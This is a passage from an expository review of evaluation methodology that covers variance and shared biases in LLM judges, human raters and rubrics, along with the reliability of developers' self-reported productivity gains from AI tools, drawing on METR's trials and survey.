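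Three judges are a small sample for estimating how much judges in general differ. With all three included, the judge-related share of the variance was 73%. Messing left out each judge in turn to check whether one unusual judge was responsible, and the share stayed between 68% and 83%. A single outlier is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but a fourth judge from outside the panel could still change the estimate considerably.

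On MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key instead of a judge, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance. Adding questions was the most efficient way to reduce error until all 200 in the pool had been used. After that, a strategy that only added questions stopped improving, while one that then averaged over several prompt wordings reached about half that error.

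Kaplan and Messing measured different things, which is why their results on the importance of judges appear to contradict each other. Kaplan tested two small open models before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples) and found that most of the noise came from the models' own variability, not from the AI judge, so more questions would have improved precision more than a better judge. Because Kaplan measured changes under the same judge, that judge's overall severity largely cancels out. Messing looked at the level of a score and how far it would move with another judge.

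Severity also drops out of a ranking if the same judges mark every model, but a judge's particular liking for one model's answers does not. *Reliability* defines a generalizability coefficient for rankings, the share of variance in models' average scores that reflects real differences between them:

G = σ²_model / (σ²_model + σ²_model×item / n + σ²_model×grader / k + σ²_residual / (nk))

As n grows, the terms divided by n shrink toward zero, but the model-by-grader term remains. If real differences between models have a standard deviation of 6 points and a single judge's bias for or against particular models has a standard deviation of 3 points, G cannot exceed 36 / (36 + 9), or 0.80. The difference between two models' scores then has a standard error of at least 4.2 points, even with unlimited questions. Using three judges would raise the limit on G to 0.92 and lower the minimum standard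 error to 2.4 points.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) treats this limit as the main problem with the habit of running more items when results are noisy. It claims that nobody had measured the limit for benchmarks with LLM judges, although the algebra had been standard for decades. Measuring it requires several judges to score the same set of models, because a single judge's preferences are indistinguishable from real differences in quality.

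### What a panel of judges is worth

The middle term of the variance formula, σ_b² / k, assumes that the graders' errors are independent. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the formula for questions about one passage applies to graders as well, and K of them are worth

K_eff = K / (1 + (K − 1)r)

independent ones. As K grows, this approaches 1/r, so graders whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 can never be worth more than two.

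Several papers have measured r for panels of LLM judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had ten open-weight models choose the better answer in each of 1,133 pairs. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used nine judges on a classification task, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shopping.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Limit with unlimited judges |
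|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

Treating the votes in the panel of ten as independent would understate the variance of the average vote by a factor of about 2.85. In the panel of nine, all the judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of these cases, the judges wrongly chose the label "contradiction", a mistake that more judges with the same tendency would repeat.

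Using different models as judges averages out more error than using different prompts. In SynthAVE, judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The panel of 21 judges was still more accurate than any of its members, so a panel can be useful even when its effective number of independent judges is low.

*RoPoLL* (2026) gives even lower limits of 2.0 judges on two data sets, where the correlation is 0.49, and 1.4 on a third, where it is 0.71. The formula requires the correlation between the judges' errors, but these seem to be correlations between their scores. Competent judges' scores agree partly because some answers really are better than others, so the true limits may be somewhat higher.

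Copies of a single judge are the most extreme case. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested such juries in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, using LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. They ran the small model Qwen3-1.7B several times on each pair, at a temperature of 0.7 so that its verdicts could vary, and took the majority vote. One copy chose the better answer in 46.3% of pairs, three copies in 47.5% and five in 48.2%. A single copy of Qwen3-4B, a larger model from the same family, chose the better answer in 61.7%.

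For the Qwen3 judges on this test, the copies' errors had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97, because a model that misjudges a pair once nearly always does so again. When errors are independent, majority voting makes a judge more accurate if it is usually right and less accurate if it is usually wrong. By the binomial formula, independent errors would have lowered accuracy from 46.3% with one copy to 44.5% with three and 43.1% with five.

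Yang and colleagues therefore replaced the binomial formula with one that allows for correlation. For each pair, they suppose that the judge has its own probability q of being right, drawn from a beta distribution with mean p and parameters

α = ps and β = (1 − p)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1

When the correlation ρ is close to 1, s is close to zero and almost every q is near 0 or 1, so extra votes change little. For the small judge, this predicts an accuracy of about 46% at every jury size. The observed gains of one or two points are small compared with the uncertainty in the single judge's accuracy, which has a 95% interval of 41.6% to 51.1%. Across all the juries of copies of one judge, predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 7.8 points on LLMBar and 9.3 points on a second data set. With the correction, the typical errors were 0.8 and 0.4 points. The correction uses a correlation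 estimated from the jury's own votes, so it explains the results better than it could have forecast them. Juries of different models also gained less than independence would predict.

Even with independent errors, a more accurate jury need not give a less biased score. Suppose the invented judge, with its sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 70%, made independent mistakes on every call. For a model with a true accuracy of 60%, a majority vote of five calls would get 93% of verdicts right, compared with 82% for a single call, but the score would still be 66%. The jury would wrongly pass and wrongly reject far fewer answers, but the difference between the two would stay at six points. A vote of three calls would give a score of 67%, and a vote of eleven would give 63%. Averaging the verdicts instead of taking a vote would leave the expected score at 66%, as would adding more questions.

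### More items or more ratings per item

Human raters cost more than calls to an LLM judge, so teams have to choose between having many items rated once and having fewer items rated several times. For a plain average, the formula for new graders on every item favors rating many items once. A fixed budget fixes the total number of ratings, nk, and therefore the second term, (σ_b² + σ_e²) / (nk). The first term, σ_a² / n, is smallest when every rating goes to a new item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also found that rankings of systems were consistently more stable when based on one rating for each of n documents than on two ratings for each of n/2 documents.

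*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion, that as many as 100 ratings per item can make a comparison more reproducible for the same budget. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) helps explain the disagreement. The researchers simulated comparisons between two models, with budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and between one and 500 ratings per item. They fitted the simulator to five sets of human labels, on topics such as toxic comments and the safety of chatbot conversations. Model A drew its responses from the same distribution as the human raters, and model B drew from a version with added noise. They then looked for the smallest budget at which a significance test could tell the two models apart.

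The best split depended mainly on the metric. For accuracy, which compares the most common response from each model with the most common one from humans, one or two ratings per item were best on four of the five data sets. Total variation compares the whole spread of responses, so it distinguishes a comment that 55% of people find toxic from one that 95% do. For that metric, the best number was between 40 and 240 ratings per item, with a total budget of 1,000 ratings or fewer. A single rating shows almost nothing about how opinions on an item are spread, and adding more items doesn't provide that information.

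In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Google's summary of the research, Korn and Welty (2026) say that reliable results often need more than ten raters per item. That advice suits evaluations that measure the range of human opinion. The article recommends more items when the aim is to match the majority vote, and more items will be the better choice for most graded benchmarks, which report an average or a share of correct answers. The simulation gave each model as many responses per item as there were human ratings, so the benefit of more raters does not come from the human ratings alone. The researchers could not afford to collect new data to check the recommended splits between items and raters.

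The simulator also assumed that ratings of different items were independent, as if a new person gave every rating. In most real data sets, each person rates many items and is about equally strict on all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) dropped that assumption and resampled raters along with items. In the toxicity data, where the same people had rated comments in batches of 20, the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. In the chatbot data, where 123 people had each rated all 350 conversations, the p-value at 5,000 ratings rose from 0.019 to 0.045. A team that has a small group of people rate everything should expect to need more ratings than the earlier simulations suggest, and should record who gave each one so that it can estimate how much the raters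 differ.

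## Where systematic bias comes from in human graders, LLM judges and rubrics

Whether extra graders help depends on how many of them make the same mistake. One grader may be stricter than the rest, or a whole class of graders, such as LLM judges, may overrate long answers. If the rubric awards points for the wrong things, every grader who applies it correctly makes the same error. For grader g in class h, the average error of a score is

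error = r + c_h + u_g

where r comes from the rubric, c_h is common to the class and u_g belongs to the individual. If k graders from one class mark an unlimited number of items, the expected squared error of their average is

(r + c_h)² + σ_u² / k

Suppose that severity again has a standard deviation of 5 points, and that the shared bias is 4 points, of which 1 comes from the rubric and 3 from a bias common to LLM judges. A single LLM judge has a root mean square error of 6.4 points, and a panel of 25 has an error of 4.1. If people without the LLM judges' common bias make up half of that panel, the error falls to 2.7 points, which still includes the 1 point of bias from the rubric because that affects every grader.

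*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, shows how to estimate some of these sources of bias by regression. Severity appears as a shift in all of a grader's scores, favouritism as an extra shift for one model's answers, and a preference for length as a slope of score against answer length. When every grader uses the same rubric, the regression can't detect bias from the rubric, because that bias affects all the scores.

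### Severity and the use of the scale

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, compared five open-weight models' scores with human scores on three collections of student essays. Llama-3.1-70B agreed best with the human raters. On a scale from 1 to 5, it scored essays by learners of English 1.04 points lower than the human raters did for grammar and 1.05 points lower for writing conventions, but its cohesion scores differed from theirs by only 0.12 points.

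The model's scores also varied less than the human scores. For grammar, the standard deviation was 0.54 points for the model and 0.69 for the humans. Adding a constant to every score would correct the model's severity but not the narrower spread, which makes good and bad essays look more alike than they are. The invented judge similarly shrinks differences in accuracy.

A large bias is easy to detect. Kucia and colleagues compared model and human scores on five essays, then ten, and so on, until the 95% interval for the average difference excluded zero. For grammar and conventions, five essays were enough, and five was the smallest number they tried. On a different collection, where Llama-3.1-70B gave one overall score and was only 0.05 points too low, they needed 515 essays in one part of the data and 1,460 in the other. The usual formula explains the contrast. If the differences between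 model and human scores have a standard deviation s, detecting an average difference b takes about

n = (1.96 × s / b)²

essays. The published figures imply an s of about 0.86 for the overall score and 0.63 for grammar, which gives about 1,100 essays and two essays. A team should not plan on such small numbers, however. The formula gives only an even chance of detection, and the researchers stopped at the first interval that excluded zero, which can happen early by luck.

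All five models, not just Llama, scored the learners' essays too low. With a short prompt, their average errors ranged from 0.66 to 1.57 points. Averaging the five models' scores would remove some of the differences between them but leave a score 1.14 points too low.

### Biases that LLM judges share

Researchers have studied position and length biases more than any others in LLM judges, but have measured them in different ways. Katoch and colleagues estimated both from the MT-Bench data. Yang and colleagues reversed the order of the answers in LLMBar and, in a separate test, added harmless padding. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges pairs that deserved a tie, using two identical answers to test position and an answer with a version nearly three times as long to test length. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, compared their preference for longer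 answers with that of human annotators.

| Study | Position | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Katoch and colleagues | In an even contest, the answer shown first wins 46% of the time (interval 44% to 52%) | An answer one standard deviation longer wins 54% of the time (51% to 57%) |
| Yang and colleagues | Reversing the order changes 32% of the weakest judge's verdicts and 12% to 15% of those from the stronger MiniMax judges | Bias score of 0.55 for the weakest judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges |
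| Soumik | Net preference for one position of 4 points at most | From a net preference of 44 points for the longer answer to 12 points for the shorter one |
| *PRIMEAPE* | On overall quality, judges choose the first answer in both orders in 16.4% of pairs, and the second in 5.4% | From 11.3 points more than people to 2.0 points less |

Katoch and colleagues report their estimates as log-odds, which the table converts to chances of winning. Their estimate for the effect of position is −0.165, with a printed interval from −0.253 to +0.076. They treat this effect as confirmed, although the interval includes zero. The upper limit may be missing a minus sign, because −0.076 would put the estimate in the middle of the interval. Their estimate for length is clearly positive, at +0.163 with an interval from 0.058 to 0.268.

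Soumik calls position bias negligible, while Yang and colleagues found that even good judges often change their verdicts when the answers swap places. Both can be right because their methods differed. Soumik subtracted the preferences for one position from those for the other, so a judge scores zero if it favours each position equally often. Yang and colleagues counted every changed verdict and used pairs designed to mislead.

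Position bias is the easiest bias to deal with. If a team randomizes the order of the answers, a constant preference for the answer shown first helps each model equally often, which slightly narrows the gap between two models but doesn't reverse it. On MT-Bench, claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, and llama-13b appeared first more often, so the judge's position preference didn't cancel out.

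Randomizing the order of answers doesn't remove length bias, which varies between judges. In Soumik's test, Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter answer, while Llama 3.3-70B strongly preferred the longer one. Better judges appear to have smaller biases of both kinds. Across the eight judges that Yang and colleagues tested, accuracy on LLMBar correlated at −0.96 with the rate of changed verdicts. That result comes from one data set, and the most recent MiniMax model still changed 14.7% of its verdicts.

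Soumik found a larger bias towards formatting. Four of the five LLM judges preferred text with markdown formatting to plain prose with the same content by a net 40 to 76 points, and GPT-4o preferred it by 10. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judges. The human figure is rough because it comes from so few people and pairs, but the gap is wide.

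Judges may also favour their own model family. Katoch and colleagues' estimate of this bias on MT-Bench is their largest, at +0.411, enough to raise a model's chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 60%. They give no uncertainty interval for it or for their estimate of how much position bias varies between judges (a standard deviation of 0.337). The model-family comparison is also weak because GPT-4 was the only judge, and OpenAI's models may have been better.

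Correcting for all the biases together gave a ranking with a Kendall correlation of 0.80 with the uncorrected one, meaning the two disagreed on one pair in ten, as described earlier. According to the paper, models from the judge's own provider moved up the most, although removing favouritism should by itself have moved them down. The paper attributes the shifts to the tournament's design, so they are poor evidence about family preference.

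*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) used a better design. Eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, with authorship hidden. For every answer, the researchers subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it from the average rank given by the other seven. Both terms rate the same answer, so its quality cancels out.

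All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average (interval 1.18 to 1.26). The preference persisted without a rubric, and telling the judges who had written each answer reduced it by only 0.09 places. The preference was about half as large in simulated conversations with patients.

Errors by the other judges can't explain this gap on their own, because judges place their own answers about 1.1 places too high on average, whichever order is correct. The eight ranks on each question average 4.5, and so do the correct ranks. If judges give their own answers an average rank of a, the other judges give those answers an average of (36 − a)/7. The difference between these two averages is 1.22, so a is about 3.4, which is about 1.1 less than the correct average of 4.5. Researchers can rarely measure a bias without reference labels, as they can here. The result doesn't show which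 judges are at fault, because one judge might be right about its own answer.

### Biases that people share

Human graders may reward length as well. In the essays with one overall score, human scores had a correlation of 0.71 with word count, against 0.47 for Llama-3.1-70B. Kucia and colleagues take this as a sign that people confuse length with quality. But stronger students may also write more, in which case a good grader's scores should rise with length. On the learners' essays, the correlation was lower for people (0.18) than for the model (0.33).

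Information about the author can influence people too. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people and language models judged online comments labelled as written by a person, an AI or both. Some of the comments contained logical fallacies. The labels biased people's judgements more than the models'. Whether a comment contained a fallacy also affected people's ratings much more than their confidence in those ratings, so a team can't rely on graders to know when they have missed an error. The experiment varied the labels but not the tone of the comments, so it does not show how much confident wording leads people to accept a wrong answer.

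Training human graders does not remove these problems. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) reanalysed 63 specialists' ratings of mathematics lessons in US primary schools. The specialists had passed a certification exam and met every two weeks to keep their standards aligned, but some still graded more harshly than others. Hardy also found racial biases in the ratings of both people and models. A model that learns from such ratings will reproduce any bias the raters have on average. Its scores may then agree closely with theirs and be wrong in the same direction.

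### Faults in the rubric

*The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026), a paper on building rubrics for legal work, points out that a grader cannot apply a criterion that the rubric omits. Suppose 60% of a model's medical answers are correct and another 10% lack only a vital warning. If the rubric does not mention the warning, even graders who apply it perfectly will report that 70% are correct.

Listing criteria can make a grader less likely to notice faults the criteria don't cover. A survey of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), calls this "criteria gap bias". It reports that rubrics make judges more accurate on ordinary samples but less accurate on adversarial ones, which are designed to fool them.

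A rubric can also omit conventions that experienced raters take for granted. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave the same criteria to three LLM judges and to Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text. On the answers where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the LLM verdicts repeated its mistake, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. On a sample of the same learners' essays that Kucia and colleagues used, human raters had put 36.3% of scores in the top two levels, but none of these judges put more than 4.2% there.

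Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters followed conventions that were not in the written criteria, such as making allowances for learners. They call this explanation exploratory, and there is evidence against it. A second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, was given the same criteria and in one of its modes matched the human scores about as often as the raters matched one another. When Kucia and colleagues replaced the short prompt with the full rubric, Llama's error on grammar barely changed, from −1.04 to −0.95. Tendencies the judges acquired in training could explain part of the harshness.

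Missing weights cause a different problem, because a judge that picks a winner between answers meeting different criteria has to supply the weights itself. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers to a question about getting to a campus. The first meets two criteria by naming two ways to travel and mentioning the cost. The second meets the other two by recommending a single option and using at most 12 words. If the first two criteria have weights of 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights reverses the result, and a rubric that lists the four criteria without weights supports neither verdict.

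To test whether judges notice this, the researchers told six open-weight models to name a winner only if it was better on some criterion and worse on none, and gave them the correct result for each criterion. On 1,345 pairs where the criteria conflicted, the models still named a winner in 9% to 81% of cases. Whenever a model chose the same answer in both presentation orders, it chose the one that won on more criteria, even though it had been told not to name a winner in such cases. Models with reasoning switched on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements on a similar test. Reasoning helps a judge follow a rule, but the judge still can't know which trade-off the rubric's writer would have wanted.

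Adding up a rubric's points can give false credit when one criterion depends on another, such as when an answer earns marks for a clear calculation that starts from the wrong formula. A rubric can also award points for qualities that are easy to fake. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one of two answers sound more confident shifted the judges' verdicts by 4 to 11 percentage points under an ordinary prompt. The shift rose to between 8 and 14 points when the prompt had the judge score separate qualities, including fluency and authority. A third method kept the shift to 2 points or less.

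A wrong score under a rubric can come from the judge or from the rubric itself. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a judge error in which the rubric required output in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed English output because the user's request was in English. A better judge would avoid that error, but it would also apply a flawed rubric more faithfully. To find errors in the rubric, someone has to judge a sample of answers without it and examine where those judgments differ from the rubric-based scores.

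Changing the grading procedure can reduce error without any new data. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, compared five ways of having a language model score open-ended answers, using five models and four benchmarks with expert grades. Grading against a single rubric gave the largest and most consistent improvement, reducing normalized mean absolute error by 9 to 25 percentage points. In several cases it was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Breaking the task into separate criteria and automatically optimizing the prompt both did consistently worse than simpler approaches.

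Mean absolute error includes both scatter and bias, so the RAND figures don't show how much of the improvement came from reducing each. Kucia and colleagues measured bias separately. For the essays with one overall score, giving Llama-3.1-70B the full rubric instead of a short prompt reduced its bias from −0.39 to −0.05 points. For the learners' essays, which needed six separate scores, the full rubric made the average bias slightly worse, from −0.66 to −0.83. More detail therefore helps on some tasks but not others, and a team has to compare the grader's scores with human scores to find out whether it helps on their task.

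### When a preference is part of the target

Some of these biases in LLM judges are arguably legitimate preferences. If users want longer answers, a judge that scores longer answers higher may be measuring the right thing. Whether a judge is biased therefore depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure.

Suppose that users choose the longer of two equally correct answers 60% of the time, and a judge chooses it 75% of the time. As an estimate of what users would choose, the judge's figure is 15 points too high. As a measure of correctness, it is 25 points too high, because a judge that ignored length would choose the longer answer half the time. Users' own preference for longer answers therefore justifies only 10 of those 25 points.

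*PRIMEAPE* suggests that people's preference for longer answers can account for a large part of LLM judges' preference for them. In Hindi, annotators preferred the longer answer for relevance in 85.6% of comparisons. Two small judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, chose the longer answer slightly less often than people did, so relative to human choices they are biased against long answers. But when the annotators called a tie and the judge did not, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time. People's preferences don't explain that excess over 50%.

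The reply works less well for the other biases. No sensible target depends on which answer the judge reads first. Favouritism towards a judge's own model can't be part of the target either, because Ansari and colleagues' eight judges all applied it in different directions. For medical questions, users might well prefer a confident answer to a correct one, but a hospital that wants to measure safety should not count that preference. The team has to choose its target before it sees the scores, because otherwise it could redefine the target to include almost any bias.

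The same problem is harder when experts disagree. In Hardy's data, only about 11% of the variance in ratings reflected lasting differences between teachers. The rest came from differences between lessons, raters and rubric items, and from unexplained variation. If further ratings were independent, a school would need about 31 ratings per teacher to raise that share to 80%. Hardy's analysis suggests that the average would stabilize if enough experts rated the same lesson, so "the average expert rating" is at least a definite target.

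An average of several graders' scores may not match any particular expert's view. Pan and colleagues used human ratings in which people had scored pairs of answers on several criteria and then chosen a winner. Predictions of each person's choice from that person's own criterion scores were wrong in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. Predictions from the average of other people's scores for the same answers were wrong in 28.8%. Both sets of predictions used the same rule for combining scores, so the additional errors came from differences in how people scored each criterion.

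A team that wants to estimate the average expert rating can treat differences between experts as variance and reduce their effect on the average by adding more experts. Any leaning that all the experts share is then part of the target, not a bias. If the team instead wants to measure how much pupils learn, the same leaning is a bias, and the team needs test results or other evidence from outside the ratings to detect it.

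## Self-reports by people and by models

A programmer who reports that an assistant saves her five hours a week is grading her own work. She knows roughly how long the week's tasks took. To work out a saving she must also know how long they would have taken without the assistant, and that week never happened. If τᵢ is the true effect of the tool on respondent i, the answer is

reportᵢ = τᵢ + b + uᵢ

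where b is the error that respondents of this kind have in common and uᵢ is the individual's own. As with a panel drawn from one class of graders, averaging more answers leaves b in place.

When people report how much a tool helps them, the bias b probably inflates the benefit they report. They may imagine doing all of this week's tasks by hand, including some they would never have started without the tool. A bug that the assistant fixed in one minute is easier to remember than the many short waits and corrections. People who chose the tool, or work for its maker, also have a reason to want it to be good. A worker who fears for his job might understate the benefit, but averaging cancels the two biases only if they are equally strong.

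### The trial of early 2025

To measure b, researchers need self-reports and a measured effect for the same work. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit, collected both for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on the study's large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI tools. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

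| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers, after the study | 20% less |
| 34 economists | 39% less |
| 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured in the trial | 19% more (interval 2% to 39% more) |

The developers' recollection was 39 points too favourable, and it would still be 22 points too favourable if the true slowdown were at the bottom of the interval. Their estimate had changed by only four points after they used the tools throughout the study. The economists did none of the tasks and stood to earn money for an accurate prediction, yet they were further off than the developers, so personal memory and personal stakes can't fully explain the error. Adding the 88 experts to the 16 developers would have made the average less accurate despite the larger sample.

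The same developers were much better at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they could not. The trial's main result also relies on self-reports, since the developers logged their own hours. But they were recording time they had spent, whereas estimating AI's effect required them to imagine something that hadn't happened. A habit of rounding up their hours would affect both conditions and largely cancel in the ratio.

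The slowdown was measured with tools from February to June 2025 and developers who already knew their large, mature projects very well. Becker and colleagues warn against extending it to other settings or later models. An analyst also can't correct a 2026 survey by subtracting the gap of about 40 points, because the gap can change even if developers get no better at judging the tools. For example, it would disappear if developers kept reporting a 20% saving while the tools improved until they really saved 20%.

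### What dropped out of the second trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and published the raw results in February (METR, 2026). Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less time for the 47 new developers (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR also has a more serious reason to distrust the estimates.

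By then, more developers were refusing to do half of their work without AI, so the trial was missing those who expected the most from AI. Of the developers who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the selection bias worse.

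An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on six tasks and 50% on another four, and all ten would take equally long without AI. The average saving is 26%. If developers hold back two of the four tasks on which AI helps most, the measured saving will be 20%, and if they hold back all four, it will be 10%. This is the selection error in Meng's formula, so recruiting more developers with the same habit would not remove it.

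Developers held some tasks back before the coin flip, so the comparison remains fair for the tasks they did submit. Abandoning tasks after the coin flip is a more serious problem. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip had ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the long ones, the average time without AI is too short, and AI looks less useful than it was even for the submitted tasks. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken, which made the logged hours less reliable.

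METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier. It says the estimates are probably a lower bound and are very weak evidence of the size of the gain. METR trusts the second trial less than the first, even though the second had more than three times as many tasks.

### The survey of 2026

With the trial in difficulty, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, and published the results in May. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On questions about the value of the work rather than speed, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

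People can sincerely report a larger gain in speed than in value. METR gives the example of someone who spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken thirty times as long by hand. Without AI, the website would have taken 120 hours and the rest of the week's work 36, for a total of 156 hours, so the person appears to be working 3.9 times as fast. But nobody would have spent 120 hours on that website without AI, and it may add little to the value of the week's work. A survey about speed therefore overstates the gain in value even if every respondent measures time perfectly.

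Answers to the three questions about value also disagreed. Respondents estimated how long the same work would have taken without AI, how many copies of themselves without AI the team would need, and what fraction of the value would have remained. The first and last questions were meant to be almost equivalent, but their answers differed noticeably. The same people answered all three, so the disagreement comes from the wording, and adding respondents would not remove it.

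Suppose a survey asks 349 people for the percentage change in task time, and their answers have a standard deviation of 30 points. The standard error of the mean is 1.6 points. With 3,490 people it falls to 0.5, and the 95% confidence interval narrows from ±3.1 points to ±1.0.

| Bias that respondents share (points) | Root mean square error, 349 people | Root mean square error, 3,490 people |
|---|---|---|
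| 0 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| 40 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

The last row uses the gap from early 2025, which may be far too large for 2026. But even with a bias of only 10 points, the survey with ten times as many respondents is hardly any more accurate. It would be more useful for comparing groups of respondents, where small samples are often the main problem.

A larger survey wouldn't necessarily reach different kinds of people. METR got responses from about 2% of the people it emailed, although the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. Collecting 3,490 answers by email at the 2% rate would take about 175,000 messages, and the answers would still come only from people willing to finish a long questionnaire about AI.

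METR has other reasons for caution. Its own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. They may have been more accurate because they knew about the 2025 trial, they may have overcorrected, or their work may include fewer tasks that suit AI. METR slightly favours the first explanation. It also looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. Two of them had published work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains.

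METR removed ten respondents who gave many inconsistent answers, and the rest were moderately consistent. Such checks can detect careless answers, but not a firm belief that a respondent applies to every question.

### Whether the bias is stable enough to track change

Surveys cost much less than trials. METR paid about 70% of its survey respondents an average of $200 each, for a total of roughly $49,000, or $140 per respondent. The first trial took about 490 hours of developers' time at $150 an hour, or about $4,600 per developer, before any staff costs. Trials also become more expensive as AI improves, because tasks done without AI take longer by comparison.

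Some work is also hard to study in a randomised trial. No company will decide at random whether its research programme for the year may use AI, but it can ask the people who run the programme. Anthropic, which develops Claude, argues in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development and that this requires evidence from inside the developers.

A biased survey can also measure change if the bias stays the same. In METR's survey, the median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. If people overstated the gain by the same factor at both dates, the factor cancels, and the true gain grew by a factor of 2 / 1.3, or 54%, in a year. If they instead overstated it by a factor of 1.5 in 2025 and 1.2 in 2026, the true growth would be 92%. If the factor rose from 1.5 to 1.8, the growth would be only 28%.

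Only the trial of early 2025 directly estimates the factor by which developers overstate their speed. They reported a 20% time saving, which corresponds to working 1.25 times as fast, but their measured speed was 0.84 times normal, so they overstated it by a factor of 1.49. For 2026 there is no matching pair of reported and measured speeds. Roughly comparing the survey's threefold speed with the second trial's 18% saving, or 1.22 times normal speed, gives a factor of about 2.5. Using the favourable end of that trial's interval gives 1.9. These figures mix different people, tasks and questions, and the trial probably understates the gain, so they don't prove that the bias grew, but they don't support the idea that it stayed constant either.

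Other evidence suggests that the bias changes over time. The low answers from METR's staff may mean that publicity about overestimation changes what people report. The distortion from the website example should grow as AI takes on more tasks that nobody would have done by hand, though asking about value reduces it. The figures for 2025 and 2026 also come from the same questionnaire, so the estimate of the past year's growth depends on how well people remember their earlier productivity. METR points out that the recalled 1.3 times roughly matches what the developers in the first trial believed at the time. This suggests that people remember their beliefs fairly well, although the developers' beliefs in that trial were wrong.

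METR hopes to survey the same people again and compare their new answers with their earlier forecasts. This would reveal inconsistent answers, but it would not detect someone who always reports twice their true gain. Until a survey and a sound trial have covered the same people at two dates, the trend in self-reports is weak evidence about the trend in productivity. Its direction is probably right, because the second trial also points towards a larger benefit from AI than the first.

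Counting output avoids the imagined week but has its own biases. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If a line of code was worth as much as before, several economic models all implied that AI had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree. The result also depends heavily on that assumption about the value of code. In the 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour of work, but took longer to complete their tasks.

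Surveys inside AI companies have often been small, and their respondents also have a stake in the answer. METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey about the use of its models, and judged that the results provided little evidence about risk. Its objections included the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. Anthropic could fix only the first of these by surveying more staff. For future surveys, METR recommends careful questions about value and answers from managers or productivity researchers, who may be better placed to compare employees with and without AI. Changing the respondents could change the bias b, though managers who bought the tools also have a stake in the answer.

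### What models report about themselves

Language models also answer questionnaires, and researchers can collect as many answers as their budget allows. They can check a model's stated confidence with only an answer key, but to check its reports about its habits, such as how cautious it is, they need a record of its behaviour and someone to judge that record.

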